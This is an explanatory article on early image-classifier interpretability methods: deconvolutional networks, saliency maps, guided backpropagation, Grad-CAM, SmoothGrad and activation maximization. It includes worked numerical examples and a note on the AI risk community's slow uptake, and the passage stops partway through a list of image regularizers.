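# Early neural network visualization and attribution methods before 2018, and why AI risk researchers were slow to take them up

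## What were researchers trying to see inside image classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows, such as "dalmatian" or "fire engine". The most accurate classifiers of the 2010s were deep neural networks. Engineers choose the form of a network's calculation, and a training procedure then uses labelled photographs to adjust millions of numbers inside the network until its labels are mostly right. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, the engineers have very little idea of how the trained network works.

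Between 2009 and 2017, researchers in computer vision and machine learning built the first widely used tools for seeing inside image classifiers. The most notable are activation maximization, deconvolutional visualization, saliency maps, network dissection and integrated gradients. All five analyze a trained network using its own arithmetic, so we need to explain that arithmetic first.

### From pixels to a label

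A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers per image. They studied a convolutional network, the standard design for image classification at the time.

The first layer of such a network consists of filters, which are small grids of weights (7 by 7 in Zeiler and Fergus's network). The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter a pixel or two and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

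Suppose a 2×2 filter has −1 in both left cells and +1 in both right cells. Each cell is multiplied by the pixel beneath it, and the products are added. The sum is 2 for a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, and −2 for the reverse. It is 0 for an evenly grey patch because the products cancel. So this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. The grid of its results across the whole image is a feature map, which shows where that kind of edge occurs. A filter together with its feature map counts as one unit of the network, and the number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation.

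Each result then passes through a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). In the example, the 2 stays the same and the −2 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Many layers also include max pooling. The program divides the feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest number from each. If an edge moves by a pixel, the pooled map usually stays the same, which helps because a dog may stand anywhere in the picture. But pooling also discards the edge's exact position, so anyone tracing a result back to the pixels has to find a way to recover it.

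The next layer applies the same steps to the feature maps of the layer below, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and so on up the network. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, explain why this design suits images. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble one another, so small local filters capture a lot. Using the same filter at every position requires far fewer weights than connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Because pooling shrinks the maps, each number in a higher layer depends on a larger part of the photograph.

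The top convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network represents the image as 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every number in the layer below, turn these into one number per class, called the class score. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the score for class c, the probability of that class is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes.

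The difference between scores and probabilities matters for the methods that follow. The probability of "goose" can rise because the score for "goose" has risen, or because the other scores have fallen. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore used the score, so that their results would reflect only the class they were studying. They also tried the probability, but the pictures were worse.

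### The 2012 contest and the reasons for looking

Convolutional networks were already old when a contest moved them to the centre of computer vision in 2012. Hadji and Wildes trace the networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron and to a network for reading handwriting that Yann LeCun published in 1998. In the contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if none of them was the right label.

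In ImageNet's official results, the winner's error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up's error was 0.26172, which rounds to 26.2%, though Zeiler and Fergus print it as 26.1%. The winner's lead stands out because the best entries of the second, third and fourth teams were so close together, all between 26.2% and 27.1%. In a separate analysis, ImageNet found that the winner beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so the lead did not come from just a few of them.

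The winning program was the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used an older approach. In that approach, as Hadji and Wildes describe it, people designed the operations that turned an image into a list of measurements, and only the classifier applied to those measurements was trained. Engineers knew what each measurement was because they had chosen it. In the winning network, training also determined the measurements, and these worked better than the ones people had designed. Researchers wanted to know what the learned measurements were.

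Some researchers made the change quickly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman belonged to the Oxford team that came third in 2012 with hand-designed measurements. By December 2013 they had trained their own convolutional network and were publishing ways to look inside it.

The first layer of an image classifier is easy to inspect. Its filters apply directly to pixels, so researchers can print the weights as small pictures and see edges or patches of colour. The weights in higher layers apply to feature maps, and a picture of them means nothing to a human viewer. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues took up this problem in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), three years before the contest, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. They observed that researchers could already compare such networks by their error rates but had few ways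 to compare what the networks had learned beyond the first layer. They hoped that pictures of individual units would help to explain how and why deep networks work.

After 2012, researchers had more pressing and more practical reasons to look inside image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus called the lack of insight into these networks "deeply unsatisfactory" as science, and said that without such insight, building better networks comes down to trial and error. They wanted to diagnose faults in a trained network and correct its design. In *Inceptionism*, a post from Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) likewise started from how little anyone understood about why some models work and others do not. Researchers had also reported single units that seemed to detect lamps or bicycle wheels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to use measurement to find out whether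 such units reflect something real about how networks organise information, and which kinds of training produce more of them. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) intended their method for users as well as engineers. It was meant to help with debugging, extracting rules from a network, and showing a doctor which part of a medical image had led to a diagnosis.

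None of these groups gave safety from advanced AI as a reason. The doctor's case comes closest, but it concerns the ordinary reliability of a product in use.

### The input gradient

Much of this work rests on one calculation, which a classifier with only two pixels is enough to explain. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the pixels, and let the score for some class be

S = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2.

When both pixels are 0.5, the score is 3. Raising only the first pixel by 0.1 increases the score to 3.3, and raising only the second by 0.1 decreases it to 2.9. The rates of change, 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, form the input gradient, written ∂S/∂x. Ignoring sign, the score is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

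In this example the input gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, but in a deep network the gradient can change from one image to another. Adding a rectifier to the weighted sum, so that S = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), is enough to cause this. With both pixels at 0.5, the sum is positive and the gradient is (3, −1), as before. With the first pixel at 0.1 and the second at 0.5, the sum is −0.2, so the rectifier outputs zero. A slight change to either pixel leaves the output at zero, so the gradient there is (0, 0). Simonyan and colleagues described the general case with a Taylor expansion. Close to a particular image I₀, the function S(I) is approximately linear, w·I + b, where the weights w are the gradient of S at I₀. These weights can be read as in the two-pixel case, but only for images very similar to I₀.

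The input gradient is easy to confuse with the gradient used to train a network. Training holds the images fixed and computes how an error measure C, averaged over many labelled images, changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, write this step as w ← w − η·∂C/∂w, where η sets its size. The input gradient is the derivative of one output for one image with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. For the two-pixel score, the derivative with respect to the first weight is x₁, the brightness of the first pixel (0.5), while the derivative with respect to that pixel is its weight, 3.

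Backpropagation, the procedure that passes derivatives from the output down through the layers during training, also computes the input gradient if it continues to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass per image. Anyone who could train a network already had the software to do this, which surely helped gradient methods spread.

### Two different questions about a network

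*Feature Visualization* (2017) names two main threads of research on making neural networks interpretable, feature visualization and attribution. Researchers use feature visualization to find what a unit or class responds to in general, and attribution to find which parts of a particular image led to the network's output.

Visualization methods produce an image of what a unit or class responds to. Qin and colleagues compare them to research on the visual cortex, where scientists look for the stimulus that a nerve cell responds to most strongly and infer from it what the cell does. Attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for one output. For a network F and an input x with n components, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of n numbers, the i-th of which is the contribution of x_i to the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline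 is a reference input, such as a black image. It is needed because blaming something for an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it.

The most active unit in a network can respond to one part of a picture while the label depends more on another. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs, which shows a car, the most active unit of the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car. But when they slid a grey square across the photograph to see how the output changed, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

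Attribution and visualization answer different questions, but both can use the same input gradient. For attribution, researchers compute the gradient once, for a real photograph, and its size at each pixel gives a saliency map. For visualization, they follow the gradient uphill for many steps, changing the image each time, to produce a synthetic picture of what the network responds to for that class. Simonyan and colleagues did both in the same paper. The deconvolutional method of Zeiler and Fergus falls between the two, since it starts from a chosen unit, as visualization does, but shows what activated that unit in one actual photograph.

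Even within attribution, the score's sensitivity to a pixel is different from the pixel's responsibility for the score. If the first pixel in the two-pixel example is black, so that x₁ = 0, it adds nothing to the score, but its gradient is still 3, the larger of the two. Researchers later disagreed about whether a map of gradients can serve as a map of responsibility.

### The five methods in order

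- **June 2009, activation maximization:** Erhan and colleagues change an input step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible.
- **November 2013, deconvolutional visualization:** Zeiler and Fergus project a unit's activation in one image back down through the layers to the pixels.
- **December 2013, saliency maps:** Simonyan and colleagues draw the size of the input gradient at each pixel as a heatmap.
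- **March 2017, integrated gradients:** Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.
- **April 2017, network dissection:** Bau and colleagues match each unit's activations against images in which people have labelled objects, textures and colours.

The best-known pictures from these years came from a June 2015 Google post by Mordvintsev and colleagues, whose technique is related to activation maximization. Google soon released the code as DeepDream, which "grew into a small art movement", according to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). The list also leaves out some methods that specialists used. Qin and colleagues, for instance, give equal space to network inversion, which reconstructs an image from a whole layer's activations to show what information the layer has kept.

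### Mechanistic interpretability and the AI risk community

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a neural network, and the term first appeared in public in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires such work to engage with a network's internal parts and to support causal claims by intervening on those parts, for example by switching one off.

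The AI risk community before 2018 was made up of researchers, funders and writers concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the early safety researchers at AI laboratories. Much of its effort went into alignment research, which is meant to make advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

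## How do deconvolutional networks and saliency maps trace an output back to the pixels?

A trained classifier computes a class score from pixels. In late 2013 two groups published methods for tracing a number high in the network back to the part of the photograph that produced it. Zeiler and Fergus built a second network that reverses the classifier's steps one at a time, while Simonyan and colleagues computed a derivative. The two methods produce very different pictures, but their calculations match at almost every step, and the important difference is at the rectifier.

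### Reversing the classifier's steps

Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus proposed deconvolutional networks in 2011 as a way to learn features from unlabeled images. In the 2013 paper, the deconvolutional network does no learning. It uses the filters of a trained classifier to carry one activation back down to the pixels.

The researcher runs the classifier on a photograph and picks an activation to explain, such as the largest in one feature map of the fifth layer. The program sets every other activation in that layer to zero. It then rebuilds the layer below by unpooling, rectifying and filtering, in that order.

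Max pooling keeps the largest number in each block but discards its position. Unpooling needs that position, so the program records it during the forward run. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches". Suppose a 2×2 block holds 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. Pooling passes the 7 upward, and the switch records "top right". If a value of 4 later comes back down to this block, unpooling writes the 4 at the top right and zeros in the other three cells. This only approximately reverses pooling, because the 1, 3 and 2 are lost, but using the recorded position keeps the edges of the final picture in the right places.

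The program then rectifies the result by setting negative numbers to zero, a step that turned out to have a large effect on the pictures. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the classifier's feature maps contain no negative numbers after the rectifier, so a valid reconstruction of them should not contain any either.

Filtering comes last. A filter condenses a patch of numbers into one number on the way up, so on the way down the program spreads one number over a patch by multiplying it by each of the filter's weights. If the edge filter described earlier, with −1 in its left cells and +1 in its right cells, receives a value of 4, the program writes −4 into the two left pixels and +4 into the two right ones. This draws a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. Where neighbouring patches overlap, the program adds the numbers up. Mathematicians call this applying the transposed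 filter. In practice, programmers flip each filter vertically and horizontally and slide it over the map as usual.

The program repeats these steps, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The resulting picture resembles a small piece of the original photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out most. Since the switches come from one photograph, the picture depends on that photograph as well as on the unit. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the pictures are not samples from the network, because the classifier cannot generate images.

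### What the units responded to

A single photograph reveals little about what a unit responds to, because a unit that responds to a brown dog on a lawn might be responding to dogs, to brown things or to lawns. Zeiler and Fergus therefore used ImageNet's validation photographs to find the nine strongest activations of each feature map, and projected each activation separately back to the pixels. They printed the nine reconstructions beside the patches of photograph that produced them. The unit probably responds to whatever the nine have in common, and it activates despite the differences among them.

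Zeiler and Fergus meant their method to improve on the activation maximization of Erhan and colleagues, which searches for the single input that activates a unit most strongly. They objected that one such example doesn't show how much the input can change while the unit keeps responding.

For layers two to five, they showed a random selection of feature maps, which makes it less likely that they picked only the prettiest ones. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and also to text. Fourth-layer units were more closely tied to particular classes, with some responding to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. Some fifth-layer units responded to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in quite different poses.

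The reconstructions revealed a pattern that could be easy to miss in the photographs alone. The nine patches for one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground were all different. In the nine reconstructions, the objects were missing and the grass behind them remained.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the reconstructions to follow the network through its training. Units in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training photographs. The upper layers needed 40 to 50 epochs to develop, which they took as a reason to let training run to the end. (Theirs ran for 70 epochs and took about 12 days on one graphics card.)

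In another test they shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs by varying amounts. Small changes greatly changed the activations of the first layer but had a much weaker effect near the top. The final output was stable when they shifted or enlarged the photographs but generally not when they rotated them. This fits the idea that higher layers respond to objects regardless of their position in the picture.

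The descriptions of individual units are much less well supported than these measurements. Zeiler and Fergus described what they saw in the pictures but did not count how many units fit such descriptions. Network dissection was a later attempt to do that count.

### Redesigning the network

Zeiler and Fergus presented the method as a way to find and fix a network's faults, and they tried it on the network that had won the 2012 contest. Its first layer moved filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the image 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. The pictures showed that these filters detected either very fine detail or very broad patches, with little in between. They also showed aliasing artifacts in the second layer, false patterns that appear when a program samples an image too coarsely, like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on the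 large stride.

They fixed this by shrinking the filters to 7 by 7 and halving the stride to 2. When they visualized the new network, the first-layer filters were more distinct, fewer were "dead", and the second layer no longer showed aliasing.

The redesigned network was also more accurate. With five guesses per photograph, a single copy had an error of 16.5%, compared with 18.2% for a single copy of the 2012 network. Zeiler and Fergus describe this 1.7-point improvement as a gain in test error, but their results table gives single-network figures for these two designs only on the validation photographs. The improvement is 1.6 points over their own replication of the 2012 network, which had an error of 18.1%.

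It is hard to say how much of that gain came from looking at pictures, because Zeiler and Fergus also restored missing connections in layers three to five and report no test of the first-layer changes alone. The 2012 team had left those connections out when they split their network across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus gained another half a point just by making the middle layers larger, a change they do not trace to any visualization. Still, the pictures pointed to a specific fault with a specific remedy, and finding that fault by trial and error would have taken longer, since each trial took 12 days.

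*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that Matthew Zeiler used the visualization technique to choose the network designs for his entry, Clarifai, which won the 2013 classification contest with an error of 11.7%. Zeiler evidently found the pictures useful, but the win doesn't show how much they contributed, because Clarifai also averaged the outputs of several large networks, which lowers error by itself.

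### Covering parts of the photograph and removing layers

A classifier might label a photograph "dog" because of the dog or because of the lawn, since dogs often appear on lawns. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photograph and reran the classifier at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation of the feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

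One of their three examples shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The classifier's top label remained "pomeranian" at most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" where the ball was still visible. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the classifier locates the object rather than relying only on the surrounding scene. That seems right for these photographs, though the unit that responded to grass suggests that the network also represents the surroundings.

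Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check the deconvolutional pictures. When the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in a unit's reconstruction, the activity of that unit's feature map fell strongly. This is good evidence because occlusion changes the input and measures the effect without a backward pass, so it does not share the assumptions of the deconvolutional network. Zeiler and Fergus said that the result validated their other visualizations too, but three photographs are limited evidence for that broader claim.

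Occlusion has a weakness too, because the square adds a new object with sharp edges to the picture, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the square affects which parts of the photograph seem important. Their software therefore lets the user choose the colour or fill the square with random pixels. Occlusion is also slow because the full classifier must run again for every position of the square.

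In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs to test whether hiding, say, the left eye changed the network's activations in the same way for every dog. Their score counts disagreements between pairs of photographs, so a lower score means more consistent changes. In layer five the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the image. In layer seven the difference had nearly vanished. They took the layer five result as a sign that this layer to some degree matches up the same parts of different dogs, although nobody had trained it to.

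They also removed some layers from their replication of the eight-layer 2012 network and trained what was left from scratch.

| Layers removed | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 7 (fully connected) | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 (convolutional) | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 (fully connected) | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

Removing layers six and seven raised the error by only about four points, which surprised Zeiler and Fergus because those two layers hold most of the network's weights. Removing layers three and four raised it by about the same amount. But removing all four raised it by 32 points. Without those four layers, the network's first guess was wrong for 71.1% of the photographs it had trained on, compared with 35.1% for the full network. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a network needs a minimum depth, and that this matters more than any particular layer.

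These results compare network designs. They don't show what layer seven did in the original network, because the remaining layers could learn to compensate for what was removed during retraining. Finding out would require switching layer seven off in the trained network and leaving everything else unchanged, as mechanistic interpretability researchers now do with much smaller parts.

### Saliency maps

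Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph I by their influence on the score S_c for a class c. If S_c were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the ranking, as in the two-pixel example. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, so they used the weights of its first-order Taylor approximation at I, which are the derivatives of S_c with respect to the pixels.

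The pixels with the largest derivatives are also the ones that need to change the least to affect the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so it needed testing.

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel and therefore three derivatives per pixel. To get a single value for the map, Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three:

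M_ij = max over colours k of |∂S_c/∂I_ijk|,

where i and j give the pixel's row and column. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, the pixel's saliency is 0.9. For each photograph they made ten maps, from ten cropped and mirrored versions of it, and averaged them. They acknowledged that Baehrens and colleagues had already used a similar technique in 2010 with another kind of classifier.

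Without the signs, the map no longer shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that maps of ImageNet photographs were still clearer without them. They suggested that this is because a white ball on a dark background gives a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative one, although both are labelled "ball". The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection.

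They also noticed that a few pixels in each photograph have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps these values, the map can be almost entirely black, so a saliency map's appearance depends partly on how it is displayed. Even a well-displayed map shows only local sensitivity, which can be close to zero for a feature that matters a lot overall. Integrated gradients was one response to this problem.

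### Finding objects without boxes

The ImageNet contest's localization task gave Simonyan and colleagues a way to test whether the salient pixels lie on the object. In this task, a program makes five guesses, each a label with a rectangular box. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* defines a guess as correct if the label is right and the area its box shares with a box drawn by a person is more than half of the total area that the two boxes cover.

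A saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so a box around the brightest pixels could easily be too small. Simonyan and colleagues used colour to extend the map to the rest of the object. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. They then used an existing program called GraphCut to divide the photograph into object and background, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of object.

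The Oxford team's localization error was 46.4%. OverFeat, the New York University network that won the 2013 task, had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on photographs with boxes, while the Oxford network was trained only on labels. The Oxford network still did better than the team's 2012 entry, which was trained with boxes, used hand-designed measurements and had an error of 50.0%. The two teams' best classification errors in 2013 were close, at 15.2% for Oxford and 14.2% for OverFeat, so most of the localization gap must have come from the boxes.

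This result depends on both the saliency map and the colour segmentation, and the contest doesn't show how much each contributed. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi later ran a similar colour segmentation from several different starting maps on 4,276 photographs with hand-marked objects. One starting map was a blurred blob, identical for every photograph. With the 2012 network, the average overlap between the result and the true outline was 57.1% starting from saliency maps, 46.3% from the blob, and 48.3% from deconvolutional pictures, hardly better than the blob. So the saliency maps did contain information about where the object was, but much of the overlap came from the colour segmentation.

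A map that marks the dog every time may still explain the network's score poorly, because the score could depend on something other than what the map marks. Researchers only began testing for this directly some years later.

### One backward pass with three rules

Simonyan and colleagues compared their derivative with the deconvolutional network one type of layer at a time. For a convolutional layer, backpropagation applies the flipped filter, which is the same filtering step that Zeiler and Fergus used. For max pooling, backpropagation and the switches both send the whole signal to the cell that held the largest number. Backpropagation does this because a slight change in any other cell would have had no effect.

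The two methods differ at the rectifier. Suppose x is the number that entered a rectifier on the way up, and r is the signal that arrives at it on the way down. Backpropagation lets r through if x was positive, while the deconvolutional network lets r through if r is positive, regardless of x.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which lets the signal through only if both x and r are positive. The table shows what each rule does with four units whose inputs (x) were 2, −1, 3 and −4 and whose returning signals (r) are 5, 6, −7 and −8.

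| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way up (x) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Signal on the way down (r) | 5 | 6 | −7 | −8 |
| Gradient: keep r if x > 0 | 5 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network: keep r if r > 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation: keep r if both > 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was inactive for this photograph, so a slight change to its input would not have changed the output, and the gradient gives it zero. The deconvolutional network passes the 6 down as though the unit had been active. Unit 3 was active and was lowering the activation that we want to explain. The gradient records this effect as −7, while the other two methods set it to zero. Guided backpropagation thus traces only the units that were active and whose activity raised the chosen activation. The resulting picture is tidier but leaves out the units that lowered the activation.

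Neither the deconvolutional network nor guided backpropagation computes a true derivative, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A gradient of −7 at unit 3 means that raising the input to that unit by a tiny amount lowers the chosen output by about seven times that amount. The 6 that the deconvolutional network gives to unit 2 has no such interpretation.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation because they had built an accurate network without max pooling, which left the deconvolutional method with no switches to use. In the network's higher layers, that method produced no sharp, recognizable structure, while guided backpropagation worked well.

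To make the comparison fairer, they added max pooling to the trained network to give the deconvolutional method switches to use. Guided backpropagation still gave better pictures, and it did so again in a network trained with pooling throughout. They judged the pictures by eye in all these comparisons.

Mahendran and Vedaldi later confirmed that the deconvolutional network differs from the gradient mainly in how it treats the rectifier. Some networks also contain a normalization step that the two methods reverse differently, but this had little effect. The gradient produced fuzzy maps concentrated on the right area, while the deconvolutional network produced crisp outlines of objects, spread more widely over the picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight combinations of rules, the outlines appeared only if the backward pass removed negative signals, and this mattered more than the switches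 did. Much of the sharpness therefore comes from the rule, so a sharp picture does not prove that the explanation is good.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also found a more serious problem. A backward pass depends on the unit it starts from, but also on what the program recorded during the forward pass, namely the switches and which rectifiers were active. They kept the records from one photograph and started from the most active unit, then from a unit chosen at random, and then from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. With each of the three rules, the pictures barely changed, especially in the deepest layers. The gradient and guided backpropagation marked whatever object was in the foreground, whichever class they started from.

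If this is right, we should be more careful with findings like the grass unit. Zeiler and Fergus chose its nine photographs because they activated that unit strongly, so the photographs are some evidence of what it responds to. But tracing another unit in the same layer back through the same photographs might have given similar pictures of grass, and Zeiler and Fergus did not report that comparison. Covering the grass with a grey square and measuring the unit's activation would have been a more direct test.

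### Attempts at cleaner maps

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. They weighted each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, added up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse, often only 14 by 14 cells, but it changes with the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it marks the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". On the VGG-16 network, the localization error of the top guess was 56.5% with Grad-CAM, compared with 61.1% with gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to about 50 copies of a photograph and averages their gradient maps. The averaged maps keep the fine detail that Grad-CAM loses and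 look cleaner than single gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare them with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses SmoothGrad and leaves it uncertain whether the speckle in gradient maps reflects the network or the method.

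## How does activation maximization produce an image of what a unit responds to?

A saliency map or a deconvolutional picture explains the network's response to one photograph, while activation maximization can work without one. The program starts from an artificial image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels along the input gradient to increase the unit's activation, sometimes for thousands of steps. Researchers read the finished image as a picture of what the unit responds to in general. That image may look nothing like a training photograph, and much of the later research on the method tried to prevent this.

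### Climbing the input gradient

In the 2009 version by Erhan and colleagues, the program keeps the network's weights fixed and gives each pixel a random brightness between 0 and 1. It runs the network on this image, computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient. It then rescales the image to the average norm of the training images. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.) The program repeats these steps until the activation hardly rises any more. In symbols, it searches for

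x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, measured before the unit's own nonlinear step, and ρ is the fixed norm. Without some limit of this kind, the program could often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on large pixel values. They maximized

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

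where S_c is the score for class c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their program started from a blank image of zeros. During training they had subtracted the average photograph from the inputs, so zero meant average brightness, and they added the average photograph back to the finished image.

The two-pixel classifier shows what this search finds in the simplest case. Its score is 3x₁ − x₂ + 2, so its weights are w = (3, −1). Let x₁ and x₂ now measure how much brighter or darker than average each pixel is. The program maximizes

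w·x + 2 − λ‖x‖².

The gradient of this expression is w − 2λx, which is zero at the best image, x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the best image equals the weights, (3, −1). If the program starts from a blank image and uses a step size of 0.1, the first two steps give (0.3, −0.1) and (0.57, −0.19), and later steps keep approaching (3, −1). A larger λ gives the same picture with less contrast. Erhan and colleagues instead fix the image's norm at ρ, which gives ρw/‖w‖, also the same picture apart from contrast.

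So the picture of a linear unit is the unit's own template, which for the edge filter described earlier is a vertical edge. Units higher up have no such formula, because rectifiers make the gradient change with the image. The search may stop at any of several peaks, depending on where it started.

Erhan and colleagues tested how often this happens in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random images for each unit. To their surprise, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with about the same activation, even in the third layer. They also tested each finished pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated only the unit it was made for. Some third-layer patterns from the digit network looked like distorted digits, and some from the natural-image network looked like corners.

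But the agreement disappeared when Erhan and colleagues enlarged the natural patches to 20 by 20 pixels. They blamed the greater variety of larger images, and doubted that a unit in a higher layer would always have a simple picture. They thought convolutional networks might avoid the problem.

Simonyan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their pictures often combined several aspects of a class. They maximized the class's score rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert also reported that scores give better pictures, but suggested that the reason may be that the softmax is hard to optimize through. When they tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to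 optimize, their pictures did not improve, which is some evidence that the dependence on other classes' scores is the real reason.

### Why the pictures fill with noise

When only the size of the image is limited, the search in a deep network usually produces high-frequency noise, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. The result looks like static to a person, but the unit responds to it strongly.

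One reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose the gradient has an average size of 0.1 and the program moves each of a photograph's 150,000 or so numbers by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation. If the network is roughly linear over such a short distance, the activation rises by about 150,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 150, even if the changes don't form any shape. Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered so slightly that people don't notice but the classifier gives a wrong label, exploit the same weakness. Training does little to remove it because natural photographs almost never contain these patterns. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images.

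This explains why the search can leave the range of natural images, but not why it favours fine patterns over coarse ones. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers a tentative explanation. In the first layer, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest had an average of 5.4. To use both kinds of information, a second-layer unit may need much larger weights on the fine filters. These weights would also multiply the gradient as it passes back to the image, so the search would change fine detail more than coarse shapes.

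*Feature Visualization* links the noise to the layers that shrink the feature maps. In the backward pass, max pooling and filters with a large stride treat neighbouring cells unequally, so each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. This does not rule out other explanations, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that nobody fully understands the noise.

A search for the input that raises a unit's activation most can correctly produce a noisy image. But researchers wanted to know which features of real photographs activate the unit, so they began to restrict the images the search could produce.

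### Blurring, clipping and smoothness penalties

Yosinski and colleagues modified the image slightly after each step uphill. Their update was

x ← r(x + η·∂a/∂x),

where η is the step size and r is an operation that makes the image more natural in some respect. They tried four such operations:

- **Decay** multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below one, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.
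- **Blurring** averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine noise.
- **Clipping by size** sets the pixels closest to zero to exactly zero, so that the background stays empty.
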